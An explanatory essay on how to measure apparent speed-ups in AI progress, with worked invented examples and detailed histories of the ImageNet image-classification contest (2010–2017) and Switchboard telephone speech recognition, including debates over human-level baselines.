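# Earlier episodes of apparent AI acceleration and what followed them

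## What it means for progress to speed up, and how to measure it

Researchers test their artificial intelligence (AI) systems on standard sets of tasks and publish the results. On several of those tests, most famously in image recognition, speech recognition and the board game Go between 2012 and 2016, the best result suddenly began to improve much faster than before. People now ask what usually follows such episodes because progress in general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, also seems to have sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as the news site Infobae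 reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Benchmarks, records and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One might consist of 10,000 photographs, each labeled by a person, and give a system one point for every label it reproduces. The system's error rate is the share of photographs it gets wrong. The record is the best score published up to a given date, so it stays the same until someone publishes a better one.

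The timing of those steps depends partly on when people choose to publish. If a laboratory starts releasing ten small upgrades in place of one large one, progress can appear to speed up with no change in the underlying work. To account for this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, one of which draws a straight line from each record to the next. The measured pace also depends on whose systems are counted. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that the pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that the industry-wide speed-up of 2024 on one composite index (a single score per system, estimated from many benchmarks) came from OpenAI's models alone, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up about a year later.

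Every benchmark has a ceiling, a score beyond which it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. The ceiling is often short of a perfect score because the answer key contains mistakes. If 300 of the 10,000 photographs are mislabelled, a system that recognised everything correctly would still have an error rate of 3%, and a system could get below 3% only by reproducing some of the labelling mistakes. Ceilings are still a problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of current models as "getting harder to measure".

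### The technique behind most of the cases

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the result after a small fixed transformation (often replacing a negative sum with zero). Training sets the weights, which start out random. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. After millions of these steps, the network can sort photographs it wasn't trained on.

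Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units, where each layer works on the output of the one below. In older image-recognition systems, engineers wrote the rules that turned pixels into features such as edges and textures, and only the final classification step was learned from data. A deep network learns the features as well. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, slide the same small filter across the whole picture, so a pattern learned in one part can be detected in any other. This requires far fewer weights. A 3-by-3 filter on a black-and-white picture has nine, while a single unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture needs 50,176.

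Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. This suits graphics processors, chips first designed for drawing video games. AlexNet, the deep convolutional network behind the 2012 leap in image recognition, was trained on two graphics processors.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It grows with the size of the network and the number of examples the network processes, and a developer can increase it by buying faster chips, buying more chips, or running them longer. Chips get faster gradually, while a budget can grow tenfold in a year, but only once. This difference helps distinguish one kind of speed-up from another.

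### Counting in halvings

An error rate cannot fall below zero, so the number of percentage points left to gain shrinks as systems improve. A drop from 40% to 36% removes a tenth of the mistakes. A drop from 8% to 4% removes half of them, and both drops are four points. For this reason it makes sense to ask how many times the error rate halves in a year:

halvings a year = log2(old error / new error) / years between the two results

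The base-2 logarithm of the old error divided by the new error is the number of times the error has halved. A fall from 16% to 4% is two halvings, and if that took four years, the pace was 0.5 halvings a year. The formula also works when the number of halvings or years isn't whole. A fall from 16% to 10% in eighteen months is log2(1.6) = 0.68 halvings. Dividing by 1.5 years gives 0.45 halvings a year, or one halving every 2.2 years.

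Rates measured over very short gaps are unreliable, though. A drop in error rate from 10% to 9% in one month works out to 1.8 halvings a year, but on a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a 10% error rate by about a point. Rates measured over a year or more are safer.

Now take an invented benchmark whose record error rate, at yearly intervals, runs 40%, 36%, 18%, 9%, 6%.

| Year | Record error | Fall in points | Halvings that year | Halvings that year if 3% of the answer key is wrong |
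|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | | | |
| 1 | 36% | 4 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 18% | 18 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 9% | 9 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 6% | 3 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Measured in points, progress was fastest in year 2 and half as fast in year 3, but measured in halvings, the two years tie. The choice of scale matters most in year 4. Progress that year was three points, less than the four points of year 1, so by that measure the burst was over. In halvings, year 4 was still nearly four times as fast as year 1.

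The last column subtracts three points from every error rate, assuming that faulty labels cost each system those points however good it is. This leaves real error rates of 37%, 33%, 15%, 6% and 3%. Progress is then fastest in year 3, and the real error rate halves in year 4, although the published rate falls by only 0.58 of a halving. A record can therefore appear to slow down well before it reaches its ceiling.

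Halvings of the error rate are a practical unit because each one means half as many mistakes, whether the task involves photographs, telephone calls or faces. But they don't directly measure ability, as the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues at length. A higher score is good evidence that one system is better than another, but little evidence of how much better, because nobody knows the shape of the curve that connects scores to ability. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a per cent may be all that matters. A machine that makes scientific discoveries might already change the world with a success rate of a few per cent, and halving its remaining failures would then matter little.

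METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty for the AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. If a system improved steadily, its time horizon would grow quickly through the easy range and then seem to slow down.

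Progress in Go and other contests between players is usually measured in Elo rating points, because these contests have no error rate. A player rated 100 points above an opponent wins about 64% of the time, whatever the opponent's rating. A speed-up means gaining more rating points per year.

### A jump, or a faster rate

Acceleration means a rise in the rate of progress. A record can also jump once and then continue at its old rate, and during the jump this looks the same as acceleration. Here are two more invented records, on tests held every two years.

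| Year | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 32% | 32% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% |
| 8 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.25% |

Both records fall at 0.5 halvings a year until year 4 and at 1 halving a year from year 4 to year 6. After that, record A goes back to 0.5 and record B stays at 1. In year 6, nobody could tell from the results which record they had. Record A stays one halving ahead of its old trend from then on. An analyst who averaged record A from year 4 to year 10 would get 0.67 halvings a year, a third above the old rate, and might report an acceleration that had ended four years earlier.

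The standard way to separate the two is to fit a line on each side of the break and let both the height and the slope change. Write h for the number of halvings achieved since the start, t for time and T for the date of the break, and let D be 0 before the break and 1 after it:

h = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here b is the old rate, c is the size of the jump, and d is the change in rate. Record A has c = 1 and d = 0, with the break somewhere between years 4 and 6. Record B has c = 0 and d = 0.5, with the break at year 4.

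A pure jump could plausibly come from a burst of spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that a company might raise training compute by an unusually large amount for one model. This brings later gains forward, but the company cannot sustain that rate of increase. Progress can also jump and speed up together. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to early data and scored each on how well it predicted later data. For the three measures that accelerated, the best curve had both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper.

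### Faster than what?

A claim that progress has accelerated compares the new rate with the rate over an earlier baseline period, so the result depends on which period is chosen. Suppose a record improves by 0.5 halvings a year for four years, by 0.1 a year for the next two, and then by 0.5 again. Progress has sped up fivefold relative to the two slow years, by about a third relative to all six earlier years, which average 0.37, and not at all relative to the first four. All three comparisons are correct, but only the full series shows that progress has recovered from a lull.

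METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the same report noted that the pace since 2024 might be nearer one doubling every 3 to 5 months, but that figure rested on six data points. Infobae reports that METR gave a similar warning about its Anthropic finding because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes the caveat differently, saying that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. In either case, the baseline would be too low and the speed-up would look too large.

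A slow baseline can create the appearance of an acceleration, but a short one can just as easily hide a real acceleration. On the one measure where Epoch AI found no speed-up, it had only about a year of data from before the suspected break, too little to detect a change with any confidence. An analyst who dates the break by looking for a bend in the curve will find bends even in pure noise. It is better to take the date from an outside event, such as the arrival of a new method, or to use a statistical procedure that penalises the extra freedom of choosing the date.

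### Four ways it can turn out

Suppose a record improved at 0.3 halvings a year, then at 1.2 for three years. If the rate stays at about 1.2 for as long as anyone can measure it, the acceleration persisted. If the rate drops to 0.6, below the peak but above the baseline, the acceleration settled. If the rate returns to 0.3 or less, the acceleration faded. This includes a pure jump like record A's, even though the improvement remains. The outcome is unreadable if the benchmark reached its ceiling, or its organisers closed it, before the later rate could be measured. The invented series of 40%, 36%, 18%, 9%, 6% settled if progress is counted in halvings and faded if it is counted in percentage points.

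Using past outcomes to guess about a new case requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes are evidence about it. Someone planning a kitchen renovation does this by asking how long other people's kitchens took. It is hard to judge which cases are similar enough. Photograph-labelling contests and models that write software share features such as deep learning and rapid growth in compute, but a photograph-labelling system could not help to build its successor. Small classes also support only loose estimates. If six out of eight cases had ended the same way, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying share would still run from about 35% to 97%.

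Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose a hundred benchmarks all improve at the same underlying pace, with luck making some years fast and others slow. Most of the eight with the most spectacular single year will look slower the year after, because the luck does not repeat, and anyone who studied only those eight would conclude that accelerations fade. Fame can also bias the sample toward leaps that led to further progress. People remember the 2012 leap in image recognition partly because so much followed from it, and an equal leap on a test that led nowhere would have been mostly forgotten. The size of these two biases is hard to estimate from famous cases alone, so some researchers count every technology or benchmark of a given kind, including those where little happened.

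## Image classification on ImageNet, 2010 to 2017 and after

The most famous of these episodes took place in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 for software that names the object in a photograph. Over its eight rounds, the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. Measured by how many times the error rate halved, more than three quarters of that progress came in the four rounds from 2012 to 2015.

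### How the contest worked

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted by the noun that describes what they show. For the contest, the organisers picked 1,000 of its roughly 22,000 categories, none a subcategory of another, and gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the photographs were labelled. Search engines supplied candidate pictures, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk voted on whether each one showed the intended object, such as a Burmese cat. From 2012 the categories included 120 breeds of dog, some of which are very hard to tell apart.

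Each photograph has one official label, though it may show several things. A picture labelled "computer keyboard" could also contain a mouse and a coffee mug, so "mouse" would be a reasonable answer. Each system could therefore name five categories per photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs whose official label was not among the five. Top-1 error allows only one guess, so it is never lower than top-5 error. Random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5%, the same as one entry scored in 2014.

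The organisers scored every system on photographs whose labels they had not released, so entrants could not adjust a system until it reproduced the answers. There were 150,000 of these photographs in 2010 and 100,000 in each later round. Teams could check their own work on a separate validation set of 50,000 photographs with public labels. The test set was large enough that chance had little effect on the scores. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92% for the 2014 winner's error rate of 6.66%.

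In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the test's categories, such as "New Zealand beach", because they could not be sensibly marked with a box. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. The classification data then stayed the same through the last round, as ImageNet (2017) confirmed in that round's rules. Results from 2012 onwards are therefore directly comparable, but those from 2010 and 2011 are only roughly comparable.

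### AlexNet

The winners of 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features. Their programs described many small patches of each photograph, mainly by the directions of the edges in them. They then condensed these descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture and passed the list to a fairly simple classifier for each category. NEC's American laboratory and its university partners won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2%, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%.

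In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a single large convolutional network, in the ImageNet competition. It had 60 million weights and took raw red, green and blue pixel values as input. A network that size can memorise its training photographs. To discourage this, the team used dropout, which switches off random units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

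AlexNet's error was 16.4%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features, had 26.2%, which was no better than Xerox's winning 25.8% in 2011. Without AlexNet, the record would not have improved in 2012. Xerox entered again, with partners, and did worse than the year before, at 27.1%. The dog breeds may have made the test harder, in which case the fall from 25.8% to 16.4% slightly understates what AlexNet achieved.

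The 2013 round drew 24 teams, more than the previous three rounds together, and the vast majority had switched to deep convolutional networks. The winner, a company called Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks and reached an error rate of 11.7%. Nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% without outside training data, so AlexNet would have come tenth.

### Deeper networks

Much of the progress over the next two years came from adding layers and finding ways to train and run deeper networks. In 2014 the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford (VGG) tested networks with up to 19 layers of weights and came second with 7.3% error. Google's entry, GoogLeNet, won with 6.7%. Its building block applies filters of several sizes side by side to pick up small and large patterns at once. Extra layers first shrink the data that the bigger filters process, which let Google make the network deeper and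 wider without much more computation.

Beyond a certain depth, adding layers to a plain network increases its errors even on the photographs it was trained on, so the problem is a failure to find good weights in training rather than memorisation. The winners of the 2015 round, from Microsoft Research, avoided this problem with residual networks, or ResNets. In a ResNet, each small group of layers computes a correction, which the network adds to the group's input. A group with nothing useful to contribute only has to learn to output zeros, which is easier than learning to copy its input exactly, as a plain group would have to. Microsoft's deepest ResNet had 152 layers and still needed less computation per photograph than VGG's networks. Combining several ResNets brought the error down to 3.57%.

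Microsoft's ResNet had an error rate of 3.567% in ImageNet's official 2015 classification results, and another team, ReCeption, had 3.581%, a difference of 14 photographs in 100,000. Although ResNet is sometimes given all the credit for that year's progress, the lowest error rate in classification would have been practically the same without it. In 2012, by contrast, the result had depended on a single entry.

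The last two winners made smaller changes. A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security won in 2016 with a combination of several networks. The 2017 winners, from the company Momenta and the University of Oxford, added a squeeze-and-excitation block, described in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and Sun, 2017). A convolutional layer produces one map for each of its filters, showing where in the image that filter's pattern occurs. The block reduces each map to one number, uses all these numbers to estimate how much each map matters for that image, and strengthens or weakens the maps accordingly.

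### How fast the record moved

The table leaves out entries that also trained on photographs from outside the contest, which makes little difference. Including them would have lowered the error for 2012 to 15.3% and for 2013 to 11.2%. In 2014 and 2017 the best entry with outside data did worse than the winner without it, and in 2016 the two were level. The errors for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from ImageNet's official results. The organisers' closing slides in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) show the same series in rounded form, along with the number of entries.

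| Round | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Halvings since last round | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | | | 35 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 | 15 |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.48 | 81 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 5.1 | 0.82 | 123 |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.90 | 157 |
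| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 172 |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.41 | 115 |

The error rate fell by 0.13 halvings in the one round before AlexNet, by an average of 0.71 a round from 2011 to 2015, and by 0.33 a round after that. AlexNet's year had by far the largest drop in percentage points, but 2014 and 2015 were both faster in halvings. The three rounds after AlexNet averaged 0.73 halvings, slightly more than AlexNet's own round. This points to an acceleration, because after a one-off jump the pace should have returned to about 0.13 in 2013.

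More entries may have helped, since the best of 157 attempts tends to beat the best of 29. But 2016 had the most entries of any round and the smallest improvement since 2011, so a shortage of entries did not cause the slowdown.

The slowdown looks worse than it was, though, because the rounds were unevenly spaced. The 2014 results were out by September 2014, and Microsoft published its winning ResNet result at least fifteen months later, in December 2015. The next results came out on 26 September 2016, according to ImageNet (2016), and the last on 17 July 2017, so each of the last two gaps was under ten months. In calendar time, the pace after 2015 was about 0.41 halvings a year, and over the last gap alone it was 0.5.

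### How far ahead of its time AlexNet was

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's advance in 2012 was worth 3, 4 or 6 years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the scale. The study is by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence for forecasting AI.

From 2010 to 2011 the error fell by 2.4 points. AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points in one year, equal to 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, so it was about 3 years ahead of the earlier trend. On a logarithmic scale, which counts halvings of the error, AlexNet's gain was 0.65, five times the previous year's 0.13, which put it 4 years ahead. The third scale is one divided by the error rate, roughly the number of photographs a system handles per mistake. That number rose from 3.5 to 3.9 between 2010 and 2011 and then to 6.1 with AlexNet, which put it nearly 6 years ahead.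 AI Impacts thinks the last two scales are more plausible than raw error. All three results are below 10 years, the threshold for a large discontinuity in the group's wider survey of technologies.

This estimate is weak because, as AI Impacts says, the contest had run only twice before AlexNet. Two results give one interval, which is too little to establish a trend, and about a third of the categories changed between them. If the true pace before AlexNet was 0.3 halvings a year, which is entirely possible, AlexNet was only about a year ahead. The same uncertainty applies to any comparison between the later rates and the rate before 2012.

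### The human score

To measure human error on this test, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and had people choose five. Untrained people struggled, mostly because they didn't know the right category existed, so the study relied on two people who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error on the same 1,500 was 6.8%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in the person's favour about once in 45 tries. The other person practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

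The "human level" on ImageNet is one person's score on 1,500 photographs. Sampling error alone leaves that person's true error rate between about 4.0% and 6.2%. People could also do much better. Of roughly 76 mistakes, 28 were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and 18 came from not knowing that a category was on the list. Practice would remove many of both. A second annotator made different mistakes. On 204 photographs that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%.

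AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives a lower human benchmark, based on five people with no training. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that median, in 2012, and ResNet passed the trained annotator in 2015, so systems went from untrained to trained human level in three years. The winning error rate kept falling, and two contests later it was less than half the annotator's 5.1%.

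### Did faulty labels cause the slowdown?

Wrong labels, which can make progress seem to slow, are rare on this test. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five mislabeled, or 0.3%. Crowded photographs are a bigger problem. Some show many more than five of the categories, with little to indicate which one the label refers to, so five guesses may not be enough. GoogLeNet got 24 of the 1,500 photographs wrong for this reason, and the trained annotator got 12 wrong.

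Taking the annotator's 12 together with the five wrong labels gives 17 photographs, or 1.1%, as a rough estimate of the errors that no system could avoid. Subtracting such a floor from every winning error changes the pace a good deal:

| Unavoidable error | Halvings a year, 2011–2015 | Halvings a year, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 points (wrong labels) | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 1.1 points (wrong labels and crowded photographs) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
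| 1.5 points | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Wrong labels alone explain almost none of the slowdown. Wrong labels and crowded photographs together explain a large part of it, and at 1.5 points the slowdown disappears. The estimate of 1.1 rests on only 17 photographs, so the true figure could well be 1.5. It could also be lower, because a network that has seen 1.2 million labelled pictures may learn which object the labels usually pick out in a crowded scene, and the annotator had no such help.

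The contest's other tasks offer a partial check. In localisation, a system had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. In detection, which began in 2013, it had to find every object from a list of 200 categories. The organisers scored detection by mean average precision, which is 100% for a perfect system and falls when a system misses an object, reports one twice or reports one that isn't there. The distance from 100% can serve as a kind of error rate. Both tasks had much more room left for improvement than classification. In 2017 the best localisation error was still 6.2%, and the best detection score was 73%.

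| Halvings between rounds | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | 2015–16 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Localisation | 0.24 | 1.49 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Detection | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Progress on all three tasks was fastest in 2015, slowed sharply in 2016 and picked up a little in 2017. The shorter gaps between the last rounds explain some of this, and the organisers replaced some of the detection photographs in 2017, which makes that year's detection figure harder to compare with earlier ones. But a floor of one or two points cannot account for the slowdown in localisation, where the error was still above 6%. It looks as though progress in image recognition generally did slow after 2015, and that the labels exaggerated the slowdown in classification.

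Localisation error fell by only about 0.25 halvings a year from 2011 to 2014, despite AlexNet. ResNet then cut it from 25.3% to 9.0% in one round, and afterwards the pace was about 0.33 halvings a year. Progress on localisation in the deep-learning years looks like one very large jump, with fairly ordinary gains before and after it, whereas in classification the fast pace lasted for four rounds.

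In the published classification figures, progress slowed after its peak but stayed faster than before AlexNet. The error rate fell by about 0.4 halvings a year at the end, compared with 0.7 in the peak years and 0.13 before AlexNet. The slowdown is better supported than the gain over the earlier pace, because the pre-AlexNet figure comes from a single interval.

### After the contest

*Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), ImageNet's announcement of a workshop that July, described the 2017 competitions as the last but gave no explicit reason. The workshop programme turned to open problems such as vision for robots, and the organisers handed the three challenges over to Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions. The competitions probably ended because classification had little left to offer as a contest. The winning error rate was far below the human one, and the two runners-up were within half a percentage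 point of the winner.

After the contest ended, ImageNet kept running a server that scores systems against the hidden test labels. It asks researchers to submit no more than twice a week, because anyone with unlimited attempts could gradually work out the answers. But most later papers instead report top-1 accuracy on the public validation set, whose labels anyone can consult while building a system. Those figures are hard to compare with the contest's results, and papers no longer have to separate systems trained on outside data, as the contest did.

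Top-1 scores also reach the limits of the labels much sooner than top-5 scores. Suppose a tenth of the photographs show two objects that would each make a fair label, and the official label is one of the two at random. A system that recognised everything perfectly would list both objects and have no top-5 errors on those pictures. With one guess, it would get half of them wrong, which caps its top-1 accuracy at 95%.

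AI Impacts looked at the record again in October 2020 and found that accuracy was still rising, but more slowly than before. The group gave no rate, so it is unclear whether progress had fallen back to the 0.13 halvings a year of 2010–2011.

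## Transcribing telephone conversations, 1995 to 2017 and after

Deep networks also sped up speech recognition from 2011 onwards. In this case, the best results had hardly improved for several years beforehand, so deep learning may have made progress faster than it was before the lull, or may only have ended the lull.

### How to score a transcript

Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's text with a reference transcript written by people, counts the words the recogniser got wrong, left out or added, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference. If someone says "we could meet on Tuesday" and the recogniser writes "we could meet Tuesday then", it has dropped one word and added another, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

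The best-known test uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that researchers began recording in the 1990s. Pairs of strangers talk about an assigned topic, with false starts and mumbling. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an evaluation whose Switchboard part has been the standard test ever since. It has 40 speakers, 2.1 hours of speech and about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point in the error rate is about 21 words. The evaluation also included CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives and is harder because people who know each other speak more casually. Government evaluations in 2002, 2003 and 2004 used new recordings.

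### What the deep network replaced

The older recognisers combined three parts. A language model estimated how likely a sequence of words was, a pronunciation dictionary broke each word into sounds, and an acoustic model estimated how well those sounds fitted the recording. The recogniser then searched for the word sequence with the best combined score.

The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures. A hidden Markov model treats each sound as a short chain of states, typically three, with a probability of staying in a state or moving to the next, so the same model can fit both a hurried vowel and a drawn-out one. The states are hidden because the recording contains only the sound. The recogniser cut the recording into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and reduced each slice to a few dozen numbers. For every state, a Gaussian mixture (a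 weighted sum of bell curves) gave the probability that the state would produce those numbers. Sounds change with their neighbours, so a large system had thousands of states.

The deep network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. It takes in about eleven neighbouring slices and outputs a probability for every state at once. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Dividing the network's output by how common the state is gives that probability, up to a factor that is the same for every state. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, suggested that the change helped so much because each Gaussian mixture needs enough examples of its own state, whereas all states share the network's layers. IBM had seen no benefit from more than about 10,000 states with Gaussian mixtures, and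 used 32,000 with networks.

Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the word error rate on calls from the 2003 evaluation from 27.4% to 18.5%, or 0.57 halvings in one step. The 27.4% came from a simple recogniser that went through each call once and did not adjust to the speaker's voice, and it was not the record. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, reported that the gain over the conventional method on Switchboard had passed 40% by 2013, and called it "arguably the largest gain" from any single technology in the field.

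### The record

A 1995 conference paper, quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), reported that typical error rates on Switchboard had been around 70% until shortly before, and that the system it described had a rate of around 50%. The table starts with a better system from the same year. The figures up to 2015 come from the history in Saon and colleagues' 2015 paper.

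| Date | Group | Word error rate | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% | Older Switchboard calls |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | Year-2000 set |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | Year-2004 set |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | Year-2000 set |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | Year-2000 set |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | Year-2000 set |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% | Year-2000 set |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | Year-2000 set |
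| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | Year-2000 set |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | Year-2000 set |

The October 2016 word error rate is often given as 5.9%. The September rate came from combining several networks. In *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) report a rate of 6.9% for the best single network.

IBM's history lists no results between its own 15.2% error rate in 2004 and the early deep-network systems, which "can easily reach 12–14%" with much simpler designs. The best of those systems had an error rate of 12.6%. Even if the whole fall from 15.2% to 12.6% had come before 2011, the error rate would have halved only 0.04 times a year in the flat years.

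| Period | Fall in word error rate | Halvings a year | Same test recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 0.23 | No |
| 1995–2004 | 43% to 15.2% | 0.17 | No |
| 2004–2011 | 15.2% to 12.6% at best | 0 to 0.04 | No |
| 2011–2017 | 15.2% to 5.1% | 0.26 | No |
| May 2015–August 2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 0.29 | Yes |

During the acceleration, error rates fell much faster than in the flat years but only slightly faster than in the late 1990s. Even that slight difference is doubtful, because the 2004 calls are harder than the year-2000 ones. A single IBM system from 2017 had an error rate of 5.5% on the year-2000 set and 7.7% on the 2004 set. On the 2004 calls, the error rate fell from 15.2% to 7.7% in thirteen years, or one halving. If all of that came after 2011, the pace was 0.16 halvings a year, about the same as in 1995–2004.

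If the error rate had kept falling at its 1995–2004 pace, it would have reached 5.1% around 2013 and about 3.4% by 2017. The actual record in 2017 was 5.1%, roughly four years behind the old trend, so deep learning had made up for only part of the progress missed in the flat years. Reduced funding, as well as the limits of the methods, may have contributed to the lull, since the government programmes behind the earlier evaluations had wound down, but nobody has separated the two effects.

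The acoustic network accounted for only part of the gains after 2011. In October 2016 Microsoft reported that a residual network, the kind of design that had won the 2015 ImageNet contest, had an error rate of 10.0% when trained on 300 hours of speech and 8.6% when trained on 2,000 hours. Adding neural language models, which use all the earlier words in a sentence to judge which word is likely to come next, lowered the rate to 6.6%, and combining several systems lowered it to 5.8%. The language models contributed the largest of these three reductions. Researchers put networks into one part of the old recogniser and then into another, which helps explain why the faster pace lasted several years.

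In 2015 Saon and colleagues put the human error rate at about 4% and predicted that machines would match it "within the next decade", probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. Two years later, Microsoft reached 5.1% with about the same amount of training data, 2,000 hours. By then the laboratories disagreed about the human error rate on this test.

### How many mistakes people make

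The 4% figure went back to a 1997 article that attributed it to a "personal communication". To get a better estimate, the Microsoft team included the year-2000 recordings in the weekly batch of audio it sent to a transcription company, without telling the transcribers that this was a test. One person typed a transcript and another corrected it. Both heard the same short, isolated stretches of speech as the machine. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's recogniser. The team therefore announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that machines had matched people. The margin on Switchboard was about twenty words, which is not statistically significant.

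IBM tried harder to find good transcribers. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), it hired three people with strong records, taught them the rules used for the reference transcripts and had a fourth person check their work. The transcribers spent 12 to 14 times the length of the audio on the first pass alone. After checking, the best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, while IBM's recogniser scored 5.5% and 10.3%. IBM concluded that machines had not reached human level on Switchboard and were far from it on CallHome.

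Both measurements are reasonable, but Microsoft measured professionals on an ordinary working day, while IBM measured something close to a best effort. IBM's figure also slightly overstates human accuracy, because it is the score of whichever transcriber did best on the test itself. The "human level" depends heavily on who does the work and how much time they take, as with the ImageNet human score, which came from one practised annotator. Stolcke and Droppo, who worked on the Microsoft system, accepted in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that more transcribers or more discussion among them would lower the human error rate further.

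The gap on CallHome matters more than the gap on Switchboard. On CallHome, IBM's transcribers left out far fewer words than Microsoft's, possibly because they could listen to the whole conversation and get used to the speakers. A machine with an 11.0% error rate there is level with Microsoft's hurried professionals but makes about 60% more mistakes than IBM's careful transcriber. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported a 5.1% error rate that August, which matched IBM's careful transcriber on Switchboard only.

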